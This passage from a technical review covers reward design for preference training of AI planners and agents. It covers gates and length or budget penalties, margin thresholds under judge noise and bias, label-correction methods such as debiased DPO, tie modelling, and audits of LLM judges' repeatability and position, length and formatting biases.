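Another remedy is to score every illegal trajectory below the lowest score a legal one can receive. *EvoFlux* (Bhandari, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this for plans made of tool calls. A plan scores 0 if it names a missing tool, leaves out a required parameter or contains a circular dependency. A judge scores each feasible plan from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including efficiency, and the plan's score is the mean. An infeasible plan can therefore never outscore a feasible one. The paper's 624 DPO pairs have score gaps from 1.0 to 9.72. Two feasible plans can differ by at most 9, so the rejected plan in at least one pair is infeasible. The ordering is sound, but the small models trained on these pairs did no better than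 untrained ones.

Ranking illegal trajectories last is easy to justify in DynaGraph, because a plan with circular dependencies cannot finish. The right order is less obvious for softer rules. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to score agents that exceed a budget of tokens, calls or steps. One reward gives every over-budget run 0, the same as a failure within budget. Another gives every over-budget run −1, so a failure within budget scores higher than a success over budget. A third subtracts a penalty that rises when runs often exceed the budget, capped at 1.0 so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget.

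Lamb and colleagues use these rewards in reinforcement learning, but the way the rewards order outcomes would also affect preference pairs. If overspending scores 0, the chosen member of every pair would be a success within budget, because all other outcomes tie. If it scores −1, the data would also contain pairs in which a failure within budget beats a success over budget. That reward is unsuitable for ranking trajectories if the developer prefers the over-budget success.

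A gate can also restrict only which response in a pair may be chosen, without changing the score. Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, combine this rule with a gate on the whole reward. They train models to explain the answers to exam questions, and an explanation scores zero if it covers too little of the correct answer. They noticed that a length penalty could push a long but valid explanation below zero, so that it lost to one that had failed the gate. They therefore require the chosen explanation to pass the gate, although they found no such cases in their data.

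This rule discards the inverted pair without reversing it, so the planner in the example would not learn to prefer either the illegal plan or the legal failure. It could still learn legality from pairs in which a success beats an illegal plan, but those pairs exist only for questions that the planner sometimes answers correctly. With a score of −1, the planner can also learn legality when every legal attempt fails, but this raises the relative probability of a long plan that got the answer wrong.

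Guo and colleagues may have had such a rule in mind. They write that the higher-scoring trajectory in each "valid pair" becomes the chosen one, but they never define the term. If a valid pair needs a legal chosen plan, the inversion cannot enter the data. Requiring both plans to be legal also excludes it, but then the planner is never trained on an illegal plan as a rejected example, and the gate in the formula has no effect. If "valid" means only that both plans answer the same question, the inversion remains possible. *Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to check actions in a graphical interface, applies the stricter kind of rule, requiring both responses to follow the output format and be complete. This makes sense there because the training is meant to teach correct verdicts rather than format. In *CuratorKIT*, by contrast, the condition on a pair concerns quality, and the rejected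 answer has to fail it.

Gates of every kind stop being useful when almost nothing passes them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends gating rewards for good behavior behind correctness, but warns of this problem and suggests starting with supervised fine-tuning, partial credit or easier tasks. In preference training, the effect depends on which part of the reward the gate covers. If every sampled plan is illegal and the gate covers the whole reward, all the scores tie and the question yields no preference pairs. DynaGraph's gate leaves the size penalty in place, so smaller illegal plans still score higher and the planner learns to write them.

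### Subtracting or multiplying the penalty

The inversion depends on subtracting the penalty from failures as well as successes. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives a general formula with separate length coefficients for correct and incorrect answers. Setting the coefficient for incorrect answers to zero would give the illegal plan and the long failure the same score, so they would not form a pair. The two successes would keep their gap of 0.088. This works well when the task score is either right or wrong, but with partial credit, there is no clear score at which the penalty should start.

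Multiplication handles partial credit without a switch. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, give wrong answers zero and multiply the quality score of correct ones by

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \ln(N+1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of reasoning steps and α sets the strength of the discount. They chose multiplication because shortening an answer then helps only if its quality survives. With an additive charge, a saving in length can make up for a loss in quality.

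If $N$ is the number of nodes plus reconstructions and α = 0.1, the short success scores 0.861 and the long success scores 0.801 with this factor. The illegal plan and the long failure both score zero. The economy pair remains at ε = 0.05, and the inverted pair no longer occurs.

The size of the economy gap now depends on the task score. If both successes had earned only 0.3 for the task, their gap would shrink from 0.060 to 0.018. With a subtracted penalty, the gap would stay at 0.088 whatever the task score. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou et al., 2026) proves the corresponding result for reinforcement learning with group-normalized rewards, where a subtracted penalty has a fixed weight and a multiplied one has a weight proportional to the task reward. When preference pairs are filtered by a threshold on the gap, the first economy comparisons removed are therefore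 those between poor trajectories, which is usually what a developer wants.

Multiplication also limits the economy gap. Raising α widens the gap only up to a point, because a strong discount pushes both scores toward zero, whereas raising λ in the subtracted version widens it without limit. For these two plans the largest possible gap is 0.108, at α = 0.5, so no value of α would keep the pair at ε = 0.12. Other discounts have different limits. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, gives failed runs zero and multiplies a successful run's score by a fixed factor for each unnecessary tool call or conversational turn. Its two factors come from human preferences between successful runs on the same task. A developer could set λ and γ the same way instead of guessing them.

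### How the penalty interacts with the threshold

When two trajectories have the same gated task score, the DynaGraph formula keeps their pair only if

$$\frac{1 + |V_l| + \gamma\eta_l}{1 + |V_w| + \gamma\eta_w} \;\ge\; e^{\varepsilon/\lambda},$$

where $w$ marks the smaller plan, which is the chosen one, and $l$ the larger. The threshold is therefore a requirement on relative size. At λ = 0.1, the larger plan must be at least 1.65 times as large for ε = 0.05 and 2.72 times for ε = 0.1, counting reconstructions and the extra 1. Against a correct plan with four nodes and no reconstructions, the wasteful plan needs at least eight nodes in the first case and 13 in the second.

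Training a model to avoid the same amount of waste is harder on larger tasks because the reward gap is smaller. Five unnecessary nodes create a gap of 0.069 when the better plan has four nodes, but only 0.021 when it has 20. A margin threshold of 0.05 keeps the preference pair for the small task and drops the one for the large task.

The penalty can also remove pairs that differ in quality. Suppose a plan with four nodes has a task score of 0.80, and a plan with nine nodes and two reconstructions has 0.95. The penalty reduces the gap between them from 0.15 to 0.062, so a threshold of 0.1 drops the pair. If the larger plan's task score were only 0.85, the penalty would reverse the ranking.

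Guo and colleagues set the threshold to filter out evaluation noise, and that noise is a good reason to distrust a small gap between two judge scores. But when two plans' answers both match the known solution, the gap between their scores comes entirely from counting nodes and stops, so a judge cannot get it wrong. A single threshold on the total score discards these reliable pairs along with the doubtful ones. A developer could instead apply the threshold only to the task scores and add a separate rule for economy, such as keeping a pair of verified successes whenever one plan is at least 50% larger than the other. Because that rule covers only successes, it would keep the economy pair in the example without readmitting the inverted one.

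A penalty can easily become irrelevant, as it does in Bao and colleagues' settings. Their score multiplies two measures, each between 0 and 1, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Because the measures are multiplied, the weights only shrink the scale and do not favor either measure. The highest possible score is 0.21, so the threshold of 0.05 is almost a quarter of that maximum. The length penalty is 0.002 per 100 words, so length alone would create a pair only if one explanation were 2,500 words longer than the other. At ordinary lengths, the penalty can change the outcome only for pairs already very close to the threshold.

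### What the DynaGraph results measure

DynaGraph scored 87.6% on StrategyQA (questions that need several facts), 82.7% on the MATH benchmark and 82.5% on FinQA (questions about financial reports). On all three, it beat the other 8-billion-parameter systems in the comparison. It also used about two-thirds fewer tokens than Reflexion, an agent that critiques its own attempts and then retries.

Guo and colleagues' ablations, which remove one component and measure the system again, cover only the repair mechanisms, so they do not test the reward design. Without patching, the average time per StrategyQA question rose from 15.3 to 29.4 seconds, and accuracy barely changed. Without branch reconstruction, accuracy on MATH fell to 41.5%. They did not remove the gate, the overhead penalty or the margin threshold, and they did not compare the planner before and after DPO. The token savings could come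 from the repair mechanisms alone, since patching a node uses fewer tokens than starting again, and the accuracy figures would be compatible with a critic that sometimes prefers illegal plans.

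## Formal analysis of noise, bias and margin thresholds

How well a margin threshold works depends on the kind of error the judge makes, and a simple model of the scores shows why. Suppose the judge's score for trajectory $y$ is

$$s(y) = q(y) + b(y) + e(y).$$

Here $q$ is true quality, $b$ is bias (a consistent error, such as a bonus for length) and $e$ is random error. Each score has a new $e$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Scoring the same trajectory again therefore changes $e$ but not $b$.

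For two trajectories, let $\Delta$ be the gap in true quality, $B$ the gap in bias, and $\mu = \Delta + B$. The score margin is $\mu$ plus the difference between two random errors, which has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With a margin threshold $t$, the probabilities of the two possible labels are

$$P(\text{first chosen}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - t}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right), \qquad P(\text{second chosen}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\mu - t}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

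where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The developer discards the remaining pairs. The calculations below use $\sigma = 1$ and illustrate this simple model. They are not measurements of any real judge, which require an audit.

### Noise

Without a margin threshold, an unbiased judge puts 24% of pairs whose true gap is 1 in the wrong order. A threshold of 2 keeps about 26% of these pairs, and about 6.6% of those kept are in the wrong order.

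Out of 1,000 such pairs, the developer would have 760 correct labels and 240 wrong ones without the threshold, and 240 correct and 17 wrong with it. The threshold removes 223 wrong labels but also 520 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a wrong label does in training, which we can't determine from the model.

Averaging several verdicts also reduces noise and keeps every pair. With three verdicts per answer, as in the self-rewarding runs, the share of misordered pairs falls from 24% to 11%, but this takes three times as many judge calls. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a number of repeated comparisons for majority voting that grows with log(1/η), where η is the acceptable chance of error. Reducing that chance from 10% to 1% therefore takes roughly twice as many comparisons. Both calculations assume independent errors.

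### Bias

In the next case, two answers are equally good but one is longer, and the judge adds 1.5 points for the extra length. The table compares this case with the previous one and with a case in which the shorter answer is better by 1 point.

| Pair | Outcome measured | No threshold | Pairs kept at threshold 2 | Outcome among kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap of 1, no bias | worse answer chosen | 24% | 26% | 6.6% |
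| Equal quality, 1.5 points for length | longer answer chosen | 86% | 37% | 98% |
| Shorter answer better by 1, 1.5 points for length | longer (worse) answer chosen | 64% | 18% | 79% |

A higher threshold reduces the effect of noise on the labels but makes them reflect the judge's bias more consistently. If the margin has size $d$, the odds that its sign matches the sign of $\mu$ are $e^{\mu d/\sigma^2}$ to 1, so larger margins match more reliably, but $\mu$ includes the bias. When the bias favors the worse answer and outweighs the quality gap, as in the last row, a higher threshold increases the share of wrong labels. Averaging verdicts has the same drawback. With three verdicts per answer, the judge in the second row would choose the longer answer 97% of the time.

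Label accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose every pair has a true gap of 1, and the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. Without a threshold, 66% of the labels are correct and 80% favor the longer answer. A threshold of 2 raises these figures to 82% and 95%. A developer who checked only accuracy would see an improvement and miss that length predicts the labels better than quality does.

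*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives what DPO learns from imperfect labels. If a label favors the first answer with probability $p$, the loss is lowest at an implicit margin of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For equally good answers, the margin should be 0. If the policy sees many pairs like those in the second row, the biased labels push it toward a margin of 1.8 without a threshold and 4.0 with one.

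More data of the same kind would not correct a bias in the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which discusses human raters, says that neural networks often tolerate random label errors fairly well, but that standard training does not remove errors that point in a consistent direction.

Asking the judge again doesn't reveal the bias either. On two equally good answers, an unbiased judge would contradict itself half the time, while the judge with the length bonus would do so only 25% of the time, so the biased judge would look more reliable.

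Swapping the order of the answers can reveal position bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a judge that independently picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time will reverse its verdict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which cannot exceed 50%. A higher reversal rate, such as the 79% measured for one judge, needs another explanation. A lower rate doesn't rule out position bias, and the test doesn't measure length bias.

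The LLM-jp-4 limit on length ratios reduces $B$ before the threshold applies, which is the right order. A developer could also estimate the length bonus and subtract it from the scores. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that when a reward relies on several misleading features, correcting one can shift the optimization toward the others. It also cites evidence that balancing length in the data lowers accuracy on prompts where people prefer the longer answer.

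### Choosing the highest and lowest scores

When a recipe pairs the highest-scoring of four answers with the lowest, the expected gap between their scores is about 2.06 standard deviations even if all four are equally good and the judge has no bias. In that case the gap comes entirely from random error, because choosing the highest and lowest scores selects the most extreme errors.

At a threshold of 2, about 49% of these prompts would yield a pair, compared with 16% if the developer compared two random answers. Sampling more answers raises this share because the expected gap grows, reaching 3.53 with 16 equally good answers. A threshold that works for random pairs is therefore too low for pairs selected this way.

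Without bias, these labels are random, so they add noise to training but no consistent preference. If one of the four answers is longer and gets the 1.5-point bonus, it gets the top score about 70% of the time instead of 25%.

*Region-Normalized DPO for Medical Image Segmentation under Noisy Judges* (2026) provides some evidence of this effect in a different task, outlining regions in medical images. With a weak judge, pairing the top-ranked candidate with the starting model's output gave an average overlap score of 0.503 late in training, compared with 0.582 for a score threshold and 0.594 for random pairing. These are averages over three runs, and the last two are too close to separate, but using the top-ranked candidate clearly did worst.

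### Correlated errors, uneven noise and whole-number scores

The model assumes that the errors on the two answers are independent. A judge might instead be harsh or lenient toward both answers to a prompt, and such shared errors cancel in the margin. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the standard deviation of the margin's random part falls from 1.41 to 1. The judge then misorders 16% of pairs with a true gap of 1, and fewer than 1% of those kept at a threshold of 2. However, it also favors longer answers even more consistently, doing so in nearly every kept pair in the equal-quality example.

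Correlation between judges is harmful, because it makes their agreement less informative. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the mean correlation between the errors of $n$ judges. At the correlation of 0.21 that they measured, ten judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones. However many such judges a developer adds, the number can never exceed $1/\bar\rho$, or about five. A rule that all judges must agree, like the one in *FinRegQA-EU*, therefore provides less protection than the number of judges suggests.

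Hossain and colleagues also tested a filter that gives less weight to agreement between judges with correlated errors. The filter helped when many judges made the same mistakes, but not when the errors were concentrated in a small group. They then used small trusted samples to choose between voting rules for eight outside datasets, and plain majority voting won on all eight.

A single $\sigma$ for all prompts is also unrealistic. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that divides the quality gap by a separate noise scale for each prompt. In the normal model used here, when noise varies across prompts, a fixed threshold favors pairs from the prompts that the judge scores least reliably. With a true gap of 1, a threshold of 2 keeps 8% of pairs from prompts with $\sigma = 0.5$,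 and nearly all of those are correctly ordered. It keeps 51% of pairs from prompts with $\sigma = 2$, and 29% of those are in the wrong order.

Khorasani and colleagues estimate a noise scale for each prompt and use it in the loss instead of discarding pairs. They cannot estimate a prompt's scale from one comparison, so they predict it from the prompt's features, and they acknowledge that the predicted scale may reflect things other than label noise. Their best version won 21.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after adjusting for answer length, against 16.4% for DPO. That version also added preference-strength margins and length normalization, so the gain cannot be attributed to the noise scale alone.

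Many judges give only whole-number scores. Rounding creates ties and can turn a gap just above 1 into a gap of 2. With a true gap of 1 and both scores rounded, about 22% of pairs tie. A threshold of 2 then keeps 41% of pairs instead of 26%, and 10% of the kept pairs are misordered instead of 6.6%. This is much like using a threshold of 1.5 on unrounded scores. Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 has the same effect as raising it to 3, so a developer has only a few distinct settings.

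### Correcting labels instead of discarding pairs

If the judge's only mistakes were random flips at a known rate $\epsilon$, a developer could correct the loss directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for this method, called robust DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\epsilon}.$$

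The second loss has the labels reversed, and subtracting it cancels the average effect of the flips. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero. The formula assumes one flip rate for every pair, but in the model above the rate is 24% at a true gap of 1 and 2% at a gap of 3. It also cannot correct a bias toward length, because the errors from that bias are not random flips.

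Correcting an unknown bias requires some labels from a better source. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine $N$ pairs labeled by a judge with a smaller set of $n$ pairs that also have trusted labels. Their method, debiased DPO, minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judged}} \ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{trusted}} w_i\,\big[\ell(\hat z_i) - \ell(z_i)\big],$$

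where $\ell$ is the DPO loss for a pair under a given label, $\hat z_i$ is the judge's label and $z_i$ is the trusted one. The first sum is ordinary DPO on the judge's labels. The second estimates how far those labels distort the loss, and the method subtracts that estimate. The weight $w_i$ corrects for any difference in how the two sets of responses were generated, and it equals 1 if the same model produced both.

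When the judge and the trusted source agree on a pair, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it simplifies to $m$, the implicit margin in favor of the trusted label, so minimizing the loss pushes $m$ up. Unlike an ordinary DPO update, this push doesn't weaken as the policy learns the pair. With few trusted labels, the policy could therefore overfit to the pairs the judge got wrong.

Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap in performance between the trained policy and the best one. The bound has three terms, proportional to $\sqrt{v/N}$, to $\sqrt{v\nu/n}$ and to $\sqrt{\nu}$ times the error in the weights, where $v$ measures the complexity of the set of possible policies and $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge disagrees with the trusted source. If $\nu$ halves, the second term stays the same with half as many trusted labels.

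The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the set of policies can represent the true reward, and that the two sources of responses overlap enough to keep the weights bounded. The weights correct for differences in responses but not in prompts. If the judge is biased mainly on coding questions and the trusted sample contains no coding questions, the correction will miss the bias.

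In the main experiments, the team flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. The table gives win rates for summarization and dialogue at a sampling temperature of 0.1. In the last row, the label errors come from a weak judge, Qwen3-1.7B, instead of random flips. Its labels agreed 62% of the time with those of a much larger model that stood in for people.

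| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summarization | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

Debiased DPO recovered 77% to 92% of the lost performance when the errors were random flips, but about 60% when they came from the weak judge. The 60% figure is more relevant to bias, because this report counts random flips as noise, despite the paper's title. However, the larger model both supplied the trusted labels and judged the final results in that test, which weakens the evidence. The experiments also did not include DPO trained only on the small trusted sample, so they do not show how much the judge's labels added.

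The same paper proposes a second method, DIPO, which estimates preference probabilities directly, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. DIPO outperformed its uncorrected baseline in every test. However, in summarization at temperature 1.0, with labels from two models, an uncorrected offline method won 74.6% of comparisons and DIPO won 67.8%.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) corrects labels without a trusted sample. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method uses each pair's implicit margin to estimate whether its label is correct, reversed or uninformative. It then mixes three losses, one that reinforces the label, one that reverses it and one that pulls the margin toward zero. With 30% of labels flipped, the trained model still won 62% of comparisons against a model trained with DPO on the original labels, while the other methods won 27% to 57%. That test used only the 80 Vicuna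 prompts, and a reward model judged the responses.

This approach can correct mistakes that conflict with what the policy has learned from other pairs, but a consistent bias creates no such conflict. Once the policy has learned to favor length, labels that favor longer answers look correct, and those that favor better but shorter answers look reversed. Cho and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the implicit margin can mislead when the policy and the reference model share systematic errors.

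### Modeling ties

A threshold discards close pairs, although near-ties are also informative. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) analyzes what happens when annotators must choose a winner even when they see no difference. It uses the Rao–Kupper model, a 1967 extension of Bradley–Terry in which a parameter $\theta \ge 1$ controls how often ties occur. If annotators break ties at random, a standard Bradley–Terry fit underestimates the strength of every preference, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. With $\theta = 3$, two equal answers tie half the time, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.77, and the error is at most 0.51.

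Their correction adds an offset to the training loss to recover the true strength. But it assumes that the judge breaks ties at random, and a judge that favors the longer answer in a tie violates that assumption.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, train on the ties directly. In their Rao–Kupper version of DPO, the probabilities of a win and a tie are

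$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, $m$ is the implicit margin and $\alpha$ is the threshold below which a judge sees no difference. They set $\alpha = \log 3$, which corresponds to $\theta = 3$. Training on a clear pair raises $m$, and training on a tie pulls it toward zero. They also tested a variant based on Davidson's 1970 model of ties, which behaves similarly.

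For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made translation and summarization worse, which supports the usual practice of discarding them. The tie-aware versions of DPO performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model.

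Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs also assigned large implicit margins to new pairs that were nearly tied. At β = 0.1, these margins had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. The experiments used BLEURT scores instead of a language-model judge, and also used BLEURT to measure the final translation quality. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applies the Rao–Kupper model to tournaments with ties, though its training method is reinforcement learning.

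Treating low-margin pairs as ties also partly limits the damage from bias. In the example with equal quality and a length bonus, 63% of pairs fall below the threshold of 2. Discarding them gives a target implicit margin of 4.0 in favor of the longer response, while labeling them as ties in the Rao–Kupper loss lowers the target to about 0.85. The target for an unbiased true gap of 1 also falls, from 2.65 to about 0.5. The policy therefore changes less, but length still counts for more than quality.

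### Large margins and the speed of training

One theoretical argument favors large margins even apart from label errors. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, derive an upper bound on the smallest gradient that DPO reaches during training. A small gradient means that training has nearly settled. One part of the bound is proportional to

$$1 + \gamma c, \qquad c = \sigma(\beta\epsilon_0)\,\sigma(-\beta\epsilon_0) - 1,$$

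where $\gamma$ represents the share of possible pairs with a large margin, at least $\epsilon_0$, both in the true preference probabilities and in the policy's own probabilities relative to the reference model. Since $c$ lies between −1 and −0.75, this part of the bound is 37.5% to 50% smaller when half of the pairs qualify than when none do. The paper concludes that developers should select pairs with large, consistent margins to speed up convergence.

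The theorem about selecting large-margin pairs restricts $\mu$ to values between 0 and 1, but its conclusion requires $\mu$ to be greater than 1. In the theorem, the developer samples these pairs at $\mu$ times their uniform rate, and $\mu\gamma c$ replaces $\gamma c$ in the bound. If $\mu$ is less than 1, the developer samples large-margin pairs less often than under uniform sampling, and the bound gets looser.

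Even with that correction, the argument gives only weak support for a margin threshold. The proof assumes a softmax policy and bounded gradients, and a tighter upper bound does not guarantee faster training. The margins in the proof also come from the true preference probabilities, while a developer sees only the judge's scores. When the policy already orders a pair correctly by a wide margin, DPO gives that pair little weight, so training may settle quickly partly because there is little left to learn. Fast convergence is no advantage if the labels are biased. In the length example, the threshold produces the kind of large, consistent preference that the policy would learn fastest.

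## Audits of judges: repeatability and bias

Audits can measure a judge's random error by giving it the same input many times and checking how much its verdicts vary. They can measure bias separately by giving it pairs that differ in one respect, such as length.

### Repeatability

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tests two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions in ten categories. Each question had two good answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Each judge compared the two answers 50 times, in random order, and scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The temperature was 1.0, the default.

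The flip rate in this paper is the share of the 50 verdicts on a question that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, because a minority of questions caused most of the flips. For each judge, eight of the 29 questions had a flip rate above 20%, and eight or ten, depending on the judge, had no flips. Verdicts were stable on knowledge and role-play questions but not on coding, writing and reasoning questions. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question. The rate can reach 67% because the judges had three possible verdicts, including a tie, although the paper calls 56% worse than a coin flip. Changes in the order of the answers may also have caused some of the flips.

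Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the averages to 2.8% and 7.9%. The prompt's wording and the choice of judge mattered more than rerunning the judge. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed or altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges' majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 questions.

A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts in 86.6% of cases. It took about three verdicts to match that majority 90% of the time, and eleven to match it 95% of the time. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts. The majority verdict still includes any bias the judge has.

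The pointwise scores of the two answers differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so with 50 scores per answer, chance alone would produce an average gap of only about 0.1. The judges' scores therefore contained small but consistent differences, which might show up in a direct comparison but not in a single pointwise score. The data do not quite support the paper's conclusion that forced comparison creates winners where no real difference exists. The paper's significance test does not address such differences, because it checks whether one model's answers score higher across all the questions, not whether the two answers to one question differ.

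In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran a much larger test at temperature 0. Ten models answered the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard (difficult requests from real chat users) and the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. Four judges compared each answer with a fixed baseline answer ten times. They also scored answers to MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Mean MT-Bench score |
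|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 7.64 |

Here the flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, so these numbers are not comparable with those from *The Coin Flip Judge?*. If a judge splits 8 to 2 over ten runs, the flip rate is 36% by this definition and 20% by that paper's.

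Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdicts about 40 times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, nearly all because its verdicts varied between runs on more comparisons. Gemini's verdicts varied on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and Haiku's on about 0.4%. On the comparisons where a judge's verdicts varied, between 34% and 40% of its run pairs disagreed, for every judge. Ayyagari did not disable the cloud platform's caching, which can return a stored verdict instead of a new one. Caching could explain part of Haiku's stability, and the true rates of change may be higher for every judge. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows.

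These errors mostly averaged out in the model rankings. With Gemini as the judge, the top five models were the same in all ten runs. But preference training uses each verdict individually, so the flip rate on single comparisons better indicates how many labels would change if a developer ran the judge again.

Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 scored the same answers almost two points apart on average (last column of the table), so a minimum score chosen for one judge may not suit another.

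### Position bias and swapping the order

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on pairs built to isolate one bias at a time. Each bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response with the tested feature minus the share in which it picks the alternative. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the judge picks the response with the feature every time.

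The test for position bias used two identical responses, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. No judge scored above 0.04 for position bias. Earlier studies had found much larger effects, and Soumik suggests that newer models have improved. But identical responses are the easiest ties to recognize, and position may matter more when different answers are about equally good.

Soumik's results suggest that a judge can have almost no net preference for the first answer and still change many verdicts when the order changes. The judges saw each of 400 MT-Bench pairs in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of the pairs. A more demanding prompt reduced this to 12.5%, which Soumik attributes to fewer conflicts between the two orders.

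*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a strong position bias for GPT-4o-mini, which favored response A on 21 of 29 questions. But response A came from GPT-4o-mini itself, so the judge could have been favoring the position, its own writing or both.

Swapping the order of the responses helped little on MT-Bench and lowered accuracy on LLMBar, where one response is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. On LLMBar, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 76.0%, GPT-4o's from 73.4% to 62.3% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 66.5% to 60.0%. LLMBar has no true ties, so conflicting verdicts in the two orders always counted as an error.

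In preference training, the developer can drop pairs on which the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. Suppose that Gemini never declared a tie and that, on pairs with conflicting verdicts, it was right equally often in each order. Its LLMBar results would then mean that it was right in both orders on 76% of pairs, wrong in both on 9% and inconsistent on 15%. Dropping the inconsistent pairs would leave 85% of the data, with 89% of the labels correct instead of 83.5%. This is a fairly good reason to swap the order when building training data, even though the same result is a reason not to do so in an evaluation.

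### Length and formatting

To test for length bias, Soumik paired 50 answers with expanded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but added no new facts. A separate test presented the same content both as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
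| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five judges favored length, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored brevity. Claude picked the shorter answer six more times than the longer one across 50 pairs, which could be chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, so a preference for Gemini's style may have raised the scores of the two Gemini judges, but it would not explain Llama's score.

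Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, including Claude, despite its slight preference for brevity.

A developer who assumes that every judge rewards length could make the data worse. For example, subtracting a length bonus from Claude Sonnet 4's scores would strengthen any preference for brevity it has. The test takes little compute, so developers can run it on the actual judge before choosing a correction.

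Four of the five judges had a larger preference for markdown than for length, and most published recipes have no rule about formatting. Some of that preference could be legitimate, since formatting can make an answer easier to read. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

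### What better prompts achieve

Soumik compared several ways of improving the verdicts, including a rubric with scores on five criteria and a prompt for step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The last column shows the results of combining both with order swapping. The figures show how often the verdict matched the human label on MT-Bench. A tie counts as correct only if the human label is also a tie.

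| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swap | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
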